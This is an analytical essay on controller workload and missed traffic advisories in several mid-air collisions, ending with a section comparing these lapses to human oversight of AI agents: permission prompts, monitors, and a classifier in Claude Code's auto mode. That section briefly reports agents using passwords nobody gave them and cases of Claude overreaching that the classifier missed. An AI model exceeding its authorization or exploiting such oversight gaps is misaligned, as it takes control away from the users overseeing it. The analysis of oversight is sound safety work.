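At Centennial, the two pilots were talking to different controllers on different frequencies, so neither could hear the calls to the other. One controller told the Cirrus pilot about the Swearingen, but the other never told the Swearingen pilot about the Cirrus. Judge Kennedy described the same arrangement of separate controllers and frequencies in an earlier lawsuit over a fatal collision between two aircraft approaching Hayward, California.

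The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the collision, published in March 2023, says the missing advisory was required. The FAA's order allowed simultaneous use of parallel runways only under certain conditions, one of which was that controllers issue pertinent traffic information. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the Cirrus pilot's failure to stay on the correct approach course, and listed the missing advisory and the pilot's speed as contributing factors. It classified the controller's error as a "forgotten action/omission".

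The NTSB didn't say how many aircraft each controller was handling or discuss workload. Sixty-nine seconds before the collision, the Swearingen was already lined up and the Cirrus was about to turn onto its base leg, so there was time for a twelve-second advisory unless the controller was busy with something else.

According to The Colorado Sun (2023), an operations manager told investigators that the tower had "light staffing" that day. A controller who had been talking to one of the pilots said that traffic volume was the airport's biggest problem and that she would open more positions to spread the work. These accounts don't establish that the Swearingen's controller was overloaded at 10:22, but overload can't be ruled out without a traffic count.

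Brian Johnson, an FAA quality assurance specialist, had noticed the missing advisories at Centennial long before the collision. The Colorado Sun reported that he wrote to a supervisor about them in March 2020 and said he never got a response. He told the investigators that controllers there had since greatly improved at giving advisories. Of the reviews described here, only his could have caught the habit before an accident.

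### North Las Vegas, July 2022

On 17 July 2022, a Piper and a Cessna on a training flight collided a quarter of a mile from the runways at North Las Vegas Airport, killing all four people aboard. The aircraft were approaching from opposite sides, and the controller had cleared the Piper to land on the left runway and the Cessna to use the right one. The Piper's pilots overshot the approach path to their own runway and lined up with the Cessna's.

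The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* lists the controller's calls to both aircraft. At 11:58 he told the Piper's crew to continue, at 12:00 he approved the Cessna's request for a short approach, and at 12:01:36 he cleared the Piper to land. Twenty-one seconds later he called the Piper again to make sure he had given the right runway. He never told either crew about the other aircraft, even though the Piper had crossed about 500 feet above the Cessna on its way in.

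RecallCheck's *PIPER PA-46-350P*, a copy of the investigators' final narrative, includes the controller's account. He was working both runways and an assistant position combined, and described the traffic as light and not complex. He had stayed silent because he expected the Cessna to be over the runway before the Piper's pilots could see it. He also thought that too many advisories could distract pilots. He called advisories to VFR aircraft an "additional duty" and was unclear about when they were required.

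That explanation concerns proximity, not workload. In the terms of paragraph 2-1-21, he judged that the aircraft would not come close enough to warrant a call. In Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary ERA22FA318*, another copy of the report, the investigators called this a "flawed expectation" that ignored the difference in performance between the aircraft. They also criticized him because, after clearing both aircraft to land, he talked to two others without watching the pair, at an airport where pilots had repeatedly lined up with the wrong runway that year.

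Investigators could use the tower's recordings to compare him with the previous controller at the position, who had given regular, clear advisories. Traffic may have differed between the two periods, but the recordings show that a controller at that position could make such calls.

The probable cause was the Piper pilot's failure to line up with the correct runway. The contributing factors were the controller's failure to give adequate traffic information or to recognize the conflict in time, and the FAA's insufficient staffing of the tower. The tower had 11 controllers, its full authorized number, and they averaged 400 to 500 hours of overtime a year. The controller said he was fatigued that day but didn't think it had affected his work. The tower's handbook called the assistant position essential to safety but required managers to fill it only "to the extent staffing resources permit",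 which was effectively a workload-permitting clause for the facility.

### Workload as an excuse and as a cause

The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Pilot's errors, other issues blamed in fatal NLV midair plane crash* described the controller as "overextended". He was overworked that month but, by his own account, was not overworked in the minutes before the collision. Investigators considered staffing one reason the accident happened, but did not accept that it explained why he gave no traffic advisory.

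The NTSB didn't excuse the missing advisories because of workload in any of the three collisions. The Teterboro controller was on a personal call, the North Las Vegas controller misjudged the danger, and investigators attributed the omission at Centennial to forgetting. A rule on workload doesn't address any of these reasons for failing to issue an advisory.

Three collisions can't show how often controllers are right to stay silent. Investigators rarely examine a busy hour in which a controller dropped ten advisories and nothing happened, so a controller who was truly overloaded may never have to justify dropping them. After a collision, investigators also know which advisory mattered, while the controller had to choose among several that looked alike.

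The same pattern appears in a near-collision at North Las Vegas in December 2023 between a departing helicopter and a small aeroplane, 1.7 miles from the airport. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), one controller was working four combined positions, although the two people in the tower could have called on a third. The controller had expected the helicopter to leave sooner, stopped scanning properly and gave neither aircraft an adequate advisory or safety alert. The NTSB attributed the probable cause entirely to the controller and didn't list the combined positions among its findings.

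### What the courts ask

The NTSB works to prevent accidents and doesn't assign legal blame. People who want compensation can sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the United States liable for its employees' negligence roughly as a private employer would be. A judge decides the case without a jury. The plaintiffs must show that the controller owed the pilot a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the harm. Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits, although its separate factual reports may be admissible, so the court must assess the controller's workload for itself.

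In *Murff v. United States*, which concerned a collision between two aircraft, the court based the government's duty to advise pilots on the FAA's regulations and on pilots' general reliance on the service. If reliance counts, a pilot who has been receiving advisories may have a claim based on more than the wording of the FAA's order.

The court also explained why pilots may need the help. According to testimony, a pilot's scan of the horizon can take 15 seconds. At their estimated closing speed of 500 feet a second, the aircraft could come 1.25 miles closer before the pilot looked at the same part of the sky again. Since the pilots had not seen each other and perhaps could not, the court called the FAA's radar screen "the only remaining means" of detecting the collision.

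Plaintiffs have won such cases at trial. In two lawsuits over another mid-air collision, the trial judge held the government liable. The appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Jolly, upheld the rulings that neither pilot had been contributorily negligent. According to Quimbee's *Lakomy v. United States*, flight attendants on a jet claimed that controllers had caused their injuries by telling the pilots too late about a nearby Cessna. The trial court ruled for the attendants, and the government appealed.

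A Cessna flew into high ground near the El Yunque peak in Puerto Rico, killing the pilot and four members of his family, and the survivors sued over the controller's conduct. The judge found for the government after a twelve-day trial. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the ruling and called the case "highly fact based". In *Redhead*, the mountain-crash case in which Judge Becker dissented, the majority also sided with the controller.

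Four or five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but courts have a sensible reason to treat traffic differently from terrain. A controller may fairly assume that a VFR pilot flying low can see the ground, but has less reason to assume that two pilots converging at 500 feet a second can see each other.

Workload matters in these cases because the FAA made it a condition of the advisory service. Kreindler, a law firm that represents crash victims, writes that a controller who becomes aware of a possible collision owes a duty to a VFR aircraft if workload permits "an alert or advisory". Under the FAA's order, workload can excuse a missing advisory but not a missing safety alert about a danger the controller has recognized, so Kreindler's summary is more favorable to the government than the order is.

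A court applying the condition would have to decide as a matter of fact whether the controller had time. Since the plaintiffs must prove negligence, a controller's unrecorded reason for staying silent tends to help the government unless other evidence contradicts it. Recordings of a two-and-a-half-minute personal call would easily contradict it, but a quiet frequency would be weaker evidence.

In *Lakomy*, the government also raised the discretionary-function exception, which bars claims over decisions that the law leaves to an official's policy judgment. The government can cite the glossary's phrase "complete discretion" in support. But a controller who skips a call is deciding how to spend ten seconds, which looks more like a matter of ordinary care than of policy. The defence is weaker still when the FAA specifies exactly when the controller must speak.

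### Advisories that the FAA took out of the controller's judgment

The FAA did that in Notice N JO 7110.802, its rule on parallel runways 1,000 feet or less apart in Class D airspace. It issued the notice on 16 April 2026 and put it into effect on 19 May. The notice lists three situations in which controllers must issue advisories to aircraft on or approaching the runways' centre lines. Two of them match the aircraft at Centennial, and the third matches North Las Vegas.

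| Who must get an advisory | When | Aircraft in the same situation |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft flying straight in | Another aircraft is turning base to the parallel runway | The Swearingen at Centennial |
| An aircraft that will turn base | Another aircraft is flying straight in to the parallel runway | The Cirrus at Centennial |
| Aircraft that will turn base from opposite sides | Each is heading for one of the parallel runways | Both aircraft at North Las Vegas |

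The FAA did not name either accident among the safety events behind the notice. It said its order has extensive separation rules for aircraft joining parallel approaches under radar but none for Class D. It also cited a recent analysis indicating that advisories reduce the risk, but gave no figures. The purpose is to make pilots less likely to fly through their own centre line towards the other runway, as happened in both collisions.

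Parts of the requirement already existed. The NTSB had found that the order required traffic information at Centennial, though only if it was "pertinent", and after the 2022 collision the FAA had made advisories mandatory at North Las Vegas for aircraft on opposing base legs. The notice replaces "pertinent" with specific situations that a supervisor can check against a recording, and extends the North Las Vegas rule to all similar airports.

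A controller can no longer withhold an advisory on the judgment that two such aircraft won't come close enough to matter, as the North Las Vegas controller did. It is less clear whether workload remains an excuse. The notice contains no workload condition, but traffic advisories are still on the FAA's list of additional services, so a safety alert elsewhere still comes first. In light traffic, a controller would have no excuse for omitting the advisory.

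The notice also leaves a good deal to judgment. None of the three situations would have covered the December 2023 near-collision between a departing helicopter and an aeroplane joining the pattern. The collision over the Hudson involved no runways.

### What happens on 24 December

FAA notices are temporary, and this one has a cancellation date of 24 December 2026, the day edition CC of the order is due. By the time a notice is cancelled, the FAA has normally moved its text into the standing order. If the FAA left the new subparagraph out of edition CC, controllers would go back to judging proximity for themselves.

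The FAA's *Approaches to Parallel Runways* (2012), an earlier rule, followed the normal course from temporary notice to standing order. It required each facility's directives to address aircraft speed on these approaches. According to the FAA, it took effect on 28 September 2012 and ended on 7 March 2013, the day the requirement became paragraph 10-3-13 of the FAA's order on running facilities. In 2026 the FAA also moved a March notice on data link messages into a standing order. The dates suggest that the FAA intends to do the same with the traffic advisory rule.

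### The price of one more required call

Suppose one controller is working both runways at a training airport on a single frequency. Each time an aircraft flying straight in meets another turning base, the controller should issue two advisories, which take 24 seconds at the twelve seconds assumed earlier for an advisory and its reply. Twelve such meetings an hour would take 4 minutes 48 seconds, or 8% of the controller's radio time.

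The average is misleading because aircraft arrive in bunches. Advisories for three meetings in two minutes would take 72 of the 120 seconds. In the earlier example of a crowded minute, first-priority calls left the controller 20 seconds, which isn't enough for one pair of these advisories. The controller would have to leave out or shorten a call that the FAA has just made mandatory.

A controller can sometimes alert both pilots with one call. Aircraft on opposite base legs fly towards each other, so the same clock position and distance may be correct for both, and both pilots hear the call. The controllers at Centennial couldn't have done this because the pilots were on separate frequencies. Each controller would have had only one call to make, but would also have had to keep track of an aircraft that was talking to the other controller.

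Controllers will delay or omit calls without a fixed trigger, such as a weather report or an advisory about a helicopter crossing the pattern, though these may sometimes matter more. A rule that names three situations protects pilots in those situations partly by taking controllers' attention away from pilots in others, and the FAA's cited analysis, as the notice describes it, covers only the benefit.

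The North Las Vegas controller's worry about distraction also deserves some weight, even though he raised it in his own defence. A pilot turning onto final approach is watching the runway, the speed and the height. Pilots who hear an advisory on every approach may come to treat it as "white noise", which is how he described conflict alerts because they went off so often. The Cirrus pilot at Centennial had been told about the Swearingen and flew into it anyway. The call that the Swearingen's pilot never received could still have helped, since that pilot was the one with time and speed under control and, as the NTSB noted, might have been able to move out of the way.

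A tower can reduce the number of required calls by avoiding the situations that trigger them. When one person is working both runways, the supervisor could close one of the patterns or space arrivals so that a straight-in aircraft lands before anyone else turns base. Flying schools would lose some practice landings, but the controller would have time for the advisories that aren't mandatory.

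## The 2025 collision near Washington: a first-priority duty missed

The controllers in the Hudson, Centennial and North Las Vegas collisions left out traffic advisories. On 29 January 2025, a controller at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport also left out an advisory, and then left out a safety alert, which is a first-priority duty. A regional jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342, collided with an Army helicopter half a mile from the airport at about 8:48 p.m. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

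### One controller for aeroplanes and helicopters

The tower had one position, called local control, for aeroplanes taking off and landing, and another for helicopters, many of which followed published routes along the Potomac River. One controller was working both positions that night. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the tower had combined them at 3:40 p.m. and had separated them for only about an hour and twenty minutes all day.

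Under the tower's procedures, the helicopter position "should normally be de-combined" on weekdays from 10 a.m. to 9:30 p.m., but the supervisor could combine it after considering traffic, weather and staffing. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Brian Soper (2026), who led the NTSB's air traffic control group, traced how the wording weakened from "must be open" in 2016 to "must normally be decombined" in 2023 and "should normally" in 2024. By then the tower had also stopped requiring supervisors to log their reasons for combining positions, so investigators could not find out why the positions were combined that day.

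The controller's traffic fell and then rose again before the collision.

| Time before the collision | Aircraft on his frequencies | Helicopters among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 1½ minutes | 12 | 5 |

The controller told investigators that he had started to feel "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. He thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller, but then a helicopter left and the traffic felt manageable. According to the analysis that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave the Senate in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), he said he would have asked if two more helicopters had arrived. He did not ask when total traffic reached 12 aircraft, and he recalled that his workload was decreasing around that time.

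Tower staff disagreed about the workload. On a scale of 1 to 5, the controller rated traffic volume 4 and complexity 3 or 4. His assistant, whose job was to watch for conflicts and help him monitor arrivals, rated volume 3 or 4 and complexity 4. The supervisor rated volume 3 and complexity 2, and said that the tower had been working "one helicopter at a time". The NTSB counted at least three helicopters at every time in the table.

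Three certified controllers were on break in the building, so the supervisor could have separated the positions, and the investigators ruled out a staff shortage as the reason for combining them. He had been supervising for more than two hours, and supervisors, unlike controllers, had no mandatory breaks. Homendy told senators that the investigators thought he was probably less alert by then, and also complacent.

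The NTSB concluded that combining the positions had increased the controller's workload and reduced his awareness of the traffic, and that the tower should have separated them. With separate positions, he would have had seven aeroplanes ninety seconds before the collision, and a colleague would have had the five helicopters. Some controllers told investigators that they preferred to combine the jobs because it avoided coordinating with a colleague. That benefit matters most when there are few helicopters, and with five on frequency, a second controller was probably more useful. The investigators claimed only that a separate controller "might" have given the helicopter crew a better and earlier advisory.

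### The last five minutes

The crew of Flight 5342 called the tower just under five minutes before the collision, while approaching runway 1. The controller asked whether they could land on runway 33 instead, which would leave a gap for aircraft waiting to take off. The crew agreed, and their new approach crossed Helicopter Route 4, which the Army crew were about to follow south.

Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet, a CRJ, was just south of the Wilson Bridge at 1,200 feet and circling to runway 33. Because of poor radio reception, the crew did not hear "circling". The jet was 6.5 nautical miles away and looked like one of several lights low in the sky, because five aeroplanes were approaching from the south. The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller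 approved. The investigators concluded that the instructor had not identified the jet and had probably picked out the wrong aircraft, if he had picked out any.

The controller did not tell the jet's crew about the helicopter. He told investigators that he had other priority duties and meant to come back to the call, and that he expected the jet to land before the helicopter reached its path. Either reason can excuse omitting an ordinary advisory, which is an additional service. But under the FAA's procedure for visual separation by a pilot, a controller must tell the other crew about the traffic if the two courses converge. The call was therefore part of the method he was using to separate the aircraft, and the NTSB describes it as required.

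Most of what he did instead was also urgent. He cleared an airliner to take off immediately because it had to be clear of the crossing runway before flight 5342 landed. He kept another aircraft rolling to its taxiway and dealt with an Air Force helicopter and a medical one. In the last two minutes, he spent 72 seconds speaking or listening on the radio. Homendy reported that he exchanged calls with six of his aircraft while responsible for six more that he did not talk to.

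The tower had assigned the assistant controller to look for conflicts, but under load she kept writing down what the helicopters were doing. The investigators criticized this because she should have been watching the aircraft and could have finished the notes once traffic eased. It is the clearest failure of load shedding in the accident.

The conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. The controller was finishing a call with the medical helicopter. He then asked the Army crew whether they had the CRJ in sight, and three seconds later he told them to pass behind it. One of the Army pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during that instruction, so the crew missed the words "pass behind". The instructor said he had an aircraft in sight and asked again for visual separation, and the controller approved it again.

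Six seconds before the collision, the instructor told the other pilot to come left and said he thought that was why the controller was asking. Turning left would have taken the helicopter away from the aeroplanes approaching runway 1, to its right, but Flight 5342 was approaching runway 33, to its left. Only 5–7% of arrivals from the south had used runway 33 in the year before the accident, so the instructor had little reason to look left unless someone told him to.

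The jet's crew could hear the controller's side of this exchange but not the helicopter's, because helicopters transmitted on a separate frequency. Their collision-avoidance system announced traffic about 19 seconds before the collision, but it does not issue climb or descend instructions that close to the ground. The crew reacted to the helicopter about one second before impact. By then, the controller was talking to another airliner.

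### Whether an alert would have been enough

The NTSB found that if the controller had given either crew a standard safety alert, with the other aircraft's position and an instruction to maneuver, that crew "could have taken immediate action to avert the impending collision". Soper told the board, more cautiously, that an alert "may have allowed" such action.

The timing supports the cautious version. The controller began his question about 20 seconds before the collision. If an alert takes eight seconds to say, as in the earlier example of two pairs in danger, the crew would have had about 12 seconds to act. A jet or helicopter can avoid another aircraft in that time, but only if its pilot responds promptly. Alerting both crews would have taken 16 seconds and left the second almost no time to act. The jet was arguably the better one to call first, because its crew were listening on another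 frequency and would have heard the whole alert, while the helicopter's crew might have missed some words because of the same press of the transmit switch.

Even a question that included the jet's direction would have been better. According to the analysis Homendy submitted, a clock position such as "ten o'clock" would have told the instructor where to look. Asking whether he had the jet in sight only invited him to repeat his earlier answer.

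The investigators suggested that the controller asked a question instead of issuing a safety alert because a question requires almost no work. For an alert, he would have had to work out the other aircraft's position, its distance and a safe maneuver. That fits the experiments in which people with too much to do tended to choose the easier of two tasks. Here, though, both calls were attempts at the same first-priority duty. The controller dealt with this pair first, as the ranking required, but he used the easier call.

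The NTSB attributes the collision only partly to the controller's omissions. Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the system's overreliance on visual separation. It then lists as additional causes the high workload of the combined positions, the inadequate advisories, the missing alerts, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong. The helicopter was at about 278 feet on a route with a 200-foot limit. After a near-collision in the same place in 2013, a group of tower staff recommended moving or removing the route, and the FAA declined.

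### A duty that starts with noticing

For about a minute and a half after the first advisory, the controller apparently recognized no danger, so he owed no safety alert. He had made the helicopter crew responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and visual separation sets no minimum distance. Without visual separation, he would have had to keep the aircraft a mile and a half apart or 500 feet apart vertically. The conflict alert sounded at about the distance where he would otherwise have been close to breaking that rule.

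Once the controller had approved visual separation, this pair of aircraft seemed to need nothing more from him, while the waiting airliner still did. He could believe he was following the FAA's ranking of duties while giving no attention to the most dangerous pair in his airspace. Ranking a duty highly protects it only if the controller recognizes when it applies.

His confidence in the helicopter crew came from long practice. A former operations manager told the NTSB that the tower relied on pilots to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart "99% of the time". This nearly always worked, which investigators thought made the exception harder to notice. The pilots' reports were also less reliable than they seemed. An experienced Army instructor said he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had seen it, because he might otherwise have to hold. He usually saw it 15 to 20 seconds later. In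 November 2024, FAA inspectors had heard a controller at the tower tell arriving crews that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopter pilots had reported it.

People can also be slow to notice a danger even when looking for one. Homendy's submission cites a 2021 study in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect an abnormal event, depending on the event. The Washington controller had 26 seconds between the alert and the collision.

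A failure to notice does not explain the last 20 seconds as well, because the controller recalled seeing that the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been. The investigators treated this as recognition of the danger, which required him to issue a safety alert at once. Paragraph 2-1-6 requires only a belief that the aircraft are unsafely close, so it is a weak defence to say that he was still finding out whether the danger was real until the instructor's second report settled the question. He also had reason to doubt that report, because the pilot's earlier report of traffic in sight had not kept the aircraft apart.

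### How often conflict alerts are false

The controller may have heard too many false alarms to take this one seriously. Alerts were common at the tower. In the 30 minutes before the collision, an alert was audible behind 18 of the controllers' transmissions. Some alerts lasted through several transmissions, and the radar replay for the last 18 minutes shows five separate alerts, or about one every three and a half minutes. Controllers told the NTSB that alerts often sounded for aircraft already flying apart, or kept sounding after the controllers had solved the problem.

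The display also gives controllers little help in sorting the alerts. Three separate calculations can trigger one, some based on where the aircraft are predicted to go and others only on where they are. The controller sees the same flashing letters and hears the same tone for all of them. Visual separation probably adds to the problem, because a pilot who is properly avoiding another aircraft by eye can still pass close enough to trigger an alert.

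Researchers have found high rates of unnecessary alerts elsewhere too. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) studied alerts for the FAA in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*. According to the NTSB's summary, they analyzed 607 conflict alerts at 22 facilities and estimated that 81–87% were nuisance alerts, which told the controller nothing useful. Controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts in airport areas, and none of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error. In 67% of the cases where controllers did act, they had done so before the alert.

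Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found a lower figure for en route centres in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They used radar tracks to check whether each of 497 alerts at five facilities was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path and how long that took. They classed 47% as false. The two estimates probably measure different things, since an alert about a real conflict that the controller has already dealt with is a nuisance but isn't false.

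*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, a 2024 paper, reports a much worse record. Experts reviewed 315 alerts that a system for upper airspace in West Africa produced over 11 months, and judged 313 of them false. A controller there could have ignored every alert for months without missing a real one. The false alarm rate evidently depends heavily on the system and the traffic.

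Wickens and colleagues found no sign that false alerts lead controllers to discount true ones. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation, and controllers often responded before the alert sounded. This is good evidence because it uses records of what aircraft did rather than controllers' opinions. But a comparison of five facilities could miss a modest effect, and the study covered en route controllers, who work mainly from radar, so its findings may not apply to tower controllers, who also look out of the window. Controllers complained about the tool in D'Arcy and Della Rocco's interviews, though they could be annoyed by it and still respond promptly.

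The evidence from Washington doesn't settle the question either. The NTSB warned that high nuisance rates "may desensitize controllers", and Katherine Wilson, who led its work on controllers' performance, called desensitization a concern at this tower. But she did not claim in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) that this controller had ignored the alert, and he probably had not. He called the Army helicopter about six seconds after the alert began, once he had finished with the medical helicopter. The supervisor did not remember the alert, which fits desensitization better, although fatigue or distraction could also explain it.

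If controllers usually act before an alert sounds, an alert about a pair of aircraft the controller has not yet dealt with deserves more attention than the average alert. The system cannot distinguish these alerts from the others. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make alerts reflect the severity of the conflict, and an FAA manager testified that software for this already exists, with different colours or tones for the different calculations.

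### What the FAA made mandatory in 2026

In March 2025 the FAA closed the stretch of Route 4 where the accident happened. In 2026 it issued three notices that reduce reliance on pilots seeing each other.

| Notice | In force since | What controllers must do | Would it have covered the Washington aircraft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N JO 7110.801 | 18 March 2026 | Stop using visual separation when a helicopter crosses the path of arriving or departing aircraft in Class B, Class C or a TRSA | Yes |
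| N JO 7110.803 | 28 October 2026 | Separate VFR from IFR aircraft under basic radar service | No, because they were in Class B airspace |
| N JO 7110.804 | 28 October 2026 | Keep radar targets from merging with less than 500 feet of height between them when a pilot is providing visual separation | Yes, if visual separation had still been allowed |

The FAA sent the March notice, *Interim Helicopter Separation Procedures* (2026), as an urgent message that took effect the same day. Under it, the controller can't choose a separation method based on how reliable the pilot sounds. Near an airliner in Class B airspace, the controller must keep the helicopter a mile and a half away laterally or 500 feet away vertically. Close to the runway, a helicopter can't pass 500 feet below an aeroplane that is at 300 feet, so the controller will usually have to hold the helicopter until the aeroplane has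 landed. On the night of the accident, this rule would have required action well before the conflict alert, whatever the instructor said he could see.

In N JO 7110.804, the FAA changed what a controller must do when visual separation is failing. Controllers previously had to advise pilots if their radar targets appeared likely to merge, but now they must order a turn or a change of altitude. Asking whether the pilot still has the traffic in sight no longer meets the requirement. The rule does not apply when a tower controller is separating the aircraft by eye, because it is part of a radar procedure.

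Under the notice, controllers must not "allow" the targets to merge, which seems to apply whether or not they have noticed the problem. Their duty to issue instructions, however, applies only if they are aware of it, as does their duty to issue a safety alert. If a controller overlooks the pair for ninety seconds and the targets merge, the controller has broken the first rule but not the second. Supervisors can at least check the first rule against a radar recording, without having to work out what the controller knew.

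In N JO 7110.803, the FAA moved work from the lowest priority to the highest. Before 28 October, a controller watching the turboprop descend towards the Cessna in Class E airspace had to give the pilots a traffic advisory if workload permitted, and a safety alert if the danger became clear. Now the controller must separate the two aircraft, which is a first-priority duty. The FAA also extended the rule on assigned courses and headings under target resolution to TRSAs, Class C and, for aircraft of up to 19,000 pounds, Class B.

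### What the new separation costs

The FAA gave no estimate of the extra work in these notices, but a rough estimate of the radio time is possible. Suppose each exchange takes ten seconds, as in the earlier example of a crowded sector. An advisory about the Cessna takes one exchange, or a little more. If the controller relies on target resolution, each pilot needs a heading and later a release from it, which takes four exchanges, or 40 seconds. Stopping the turboprop's descent 500 feet above the Cessna takes one exchange, and resuming it takes another. So a busy controller will probably prefer altitude to headings where there is room.

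Helicopters at a busy airport take more of a controller's time. Approving a request for visual separation takes two or three seconds, while holding a helicopter and then releasing it takes two exchanges. Holding and releasing each of the five helicopters on the Washington controller's frequency once would have taken 100 seconds, in a period when he was already using the radio more than half the time. In the analysis Homendy gave senators in February, before the first notice, the investigators wrote that applying the Class B minimums at all times in Washington would probably mean frequent holds for helicopters. It could also mean frequent go-arounds, in which an aeroplane abandons its landing and climbs away to try again. Both would add to controllers' workload and to congestion.

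These calls are now first priority, so controllers will have less time for advisories, weather reports and direct routes unless the FAA reduces the traffic. It did this in Washington in February 2025, cutting good-weather arrivals on runway 1 from 36 an hour to 30. In 2023, staff at the approach control facility that feeds the airport had asked for a cut to 32. According to the tower's operations manager, district management called that request "too political".

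## Which checks on AI agents exist, and which already lapse

The Washington controller had 26 seconds between the conflict alert and the collision. A person supervising an AI agent usually has more time and more chances to step in, because they can examine the agent's plan before it starts, its actions while it works and its results afterwards. But nearly all of these checks take someone's attention, and people already skip some of them without any rule about which to skip.

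### Six kinds of check

Suppose an employee asks an agent to remove old customer accounts from a company's database and update the program that uses them. The agent first writes a plan, which the employee can reject if it would delete accounts that are only inactive. It then asks permission to run each command, and the employee can refuse one that would delete records from the live database instead of a test copy. An automated monitor that examines the agent's actions can block the same command or alert someone.

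After an agent finishes changing a program, a colleague can review the new code for mistakes. Someone can later read a sample of the agents' activity logs and may find that agents often use passwords nobody gave them for the task. If customers' data goes missing, auditors can try to reconstruct what happened.

| Check | What it can catch | What it costs people |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a plan | A misunderstood goal or a bad method, before any harm | One decision per task, by someone who understands the task |
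| Approval of single actions | A harmful command just before it runs | Dozens or hundreds of decisions a day |
| Automated monitor | Harmful actions of the kinds it can recognize | Little until it raises an alert, then an investigation |
| Review of finished work | Mistakes in the result before other people rely on it | More time as agents produce more |
| Sampling of logs | Habits that recur across many tasks | As much time as the reviewer chooses to spend |
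| Later audit | How a failure happened | Days of work, after the harm |

Sampling is likely to catch a habit but miss a single event. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of sessions has a 5% chance of seeing any particular one. If agents misuse a password in 50 sessions, the reviewer has a 92% chance of seeing at least one of those sessions. The missing traffic advisories at Centennial were such a habit, and an FAA specialist noticed them more than a year before the collision.

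*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use across 26 fields, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

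### How people answer permission prompts

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked all users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%, but reported that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented.

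Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another method. To measure whether people read the approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm.

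Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked the same commands in 937 of the 1,053 cases, or 89%. The testers stopped only six commands that the monitor allowed, so both checks together would have caught 943.

The testers had nothing to lose because they were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to support a change in its product. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss because the stakes were just as low at the start, although people may tire of a paid study sooner than of their own work.

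Users also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules covered every command, so they removed the check on dangerous ones too. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether. No policy told these users which commands were safe to leave unchecked.

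According to Blockchain News, reporting on an Anthropic study, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the company explains that experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action and instead step in only when needed. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since those who disliked the tool would have left.

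Interrupting an agent may be a better use of the user's attention than approving every command, but like the controller's safety alert, it depends on someone first noticing that something is wrong. A user who has stepped away won't see a dangerous command that they would have seen, at least briefly, if they had to approve each one.

### Handing the prompts to a program

Anthropic responded by giving most of these decisions to a program. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams. In auto mode, the agent may read and search files without any check. It may also edit files inside the user's project, because the user can inspect and undo those changes later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether each one is dangerous and whether the user authorized it.

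In Anthropic's tests, an early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The controller in *Redhead* made a similar mistake when he saw the aircraft's low altitude and assumed the pilot could see the ground.

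The sample of 52 is small, and the 89% success rate in the testers' experiment came from commands that were obviously dangerous. Anthropic describes auto mode as a clear improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every prompt, which the experiment suggests few people do.

A wrong block also takes up less of a user's attention than a false conflict alert takes up of a controller's. The classifier usually sends its refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer method, and the user may never hear of it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program hands the decision back to the user. This saves the user's attention for sessions with repeated trouble, but a user who has read no prompts for three hours may have lost track of what the agent is doing.

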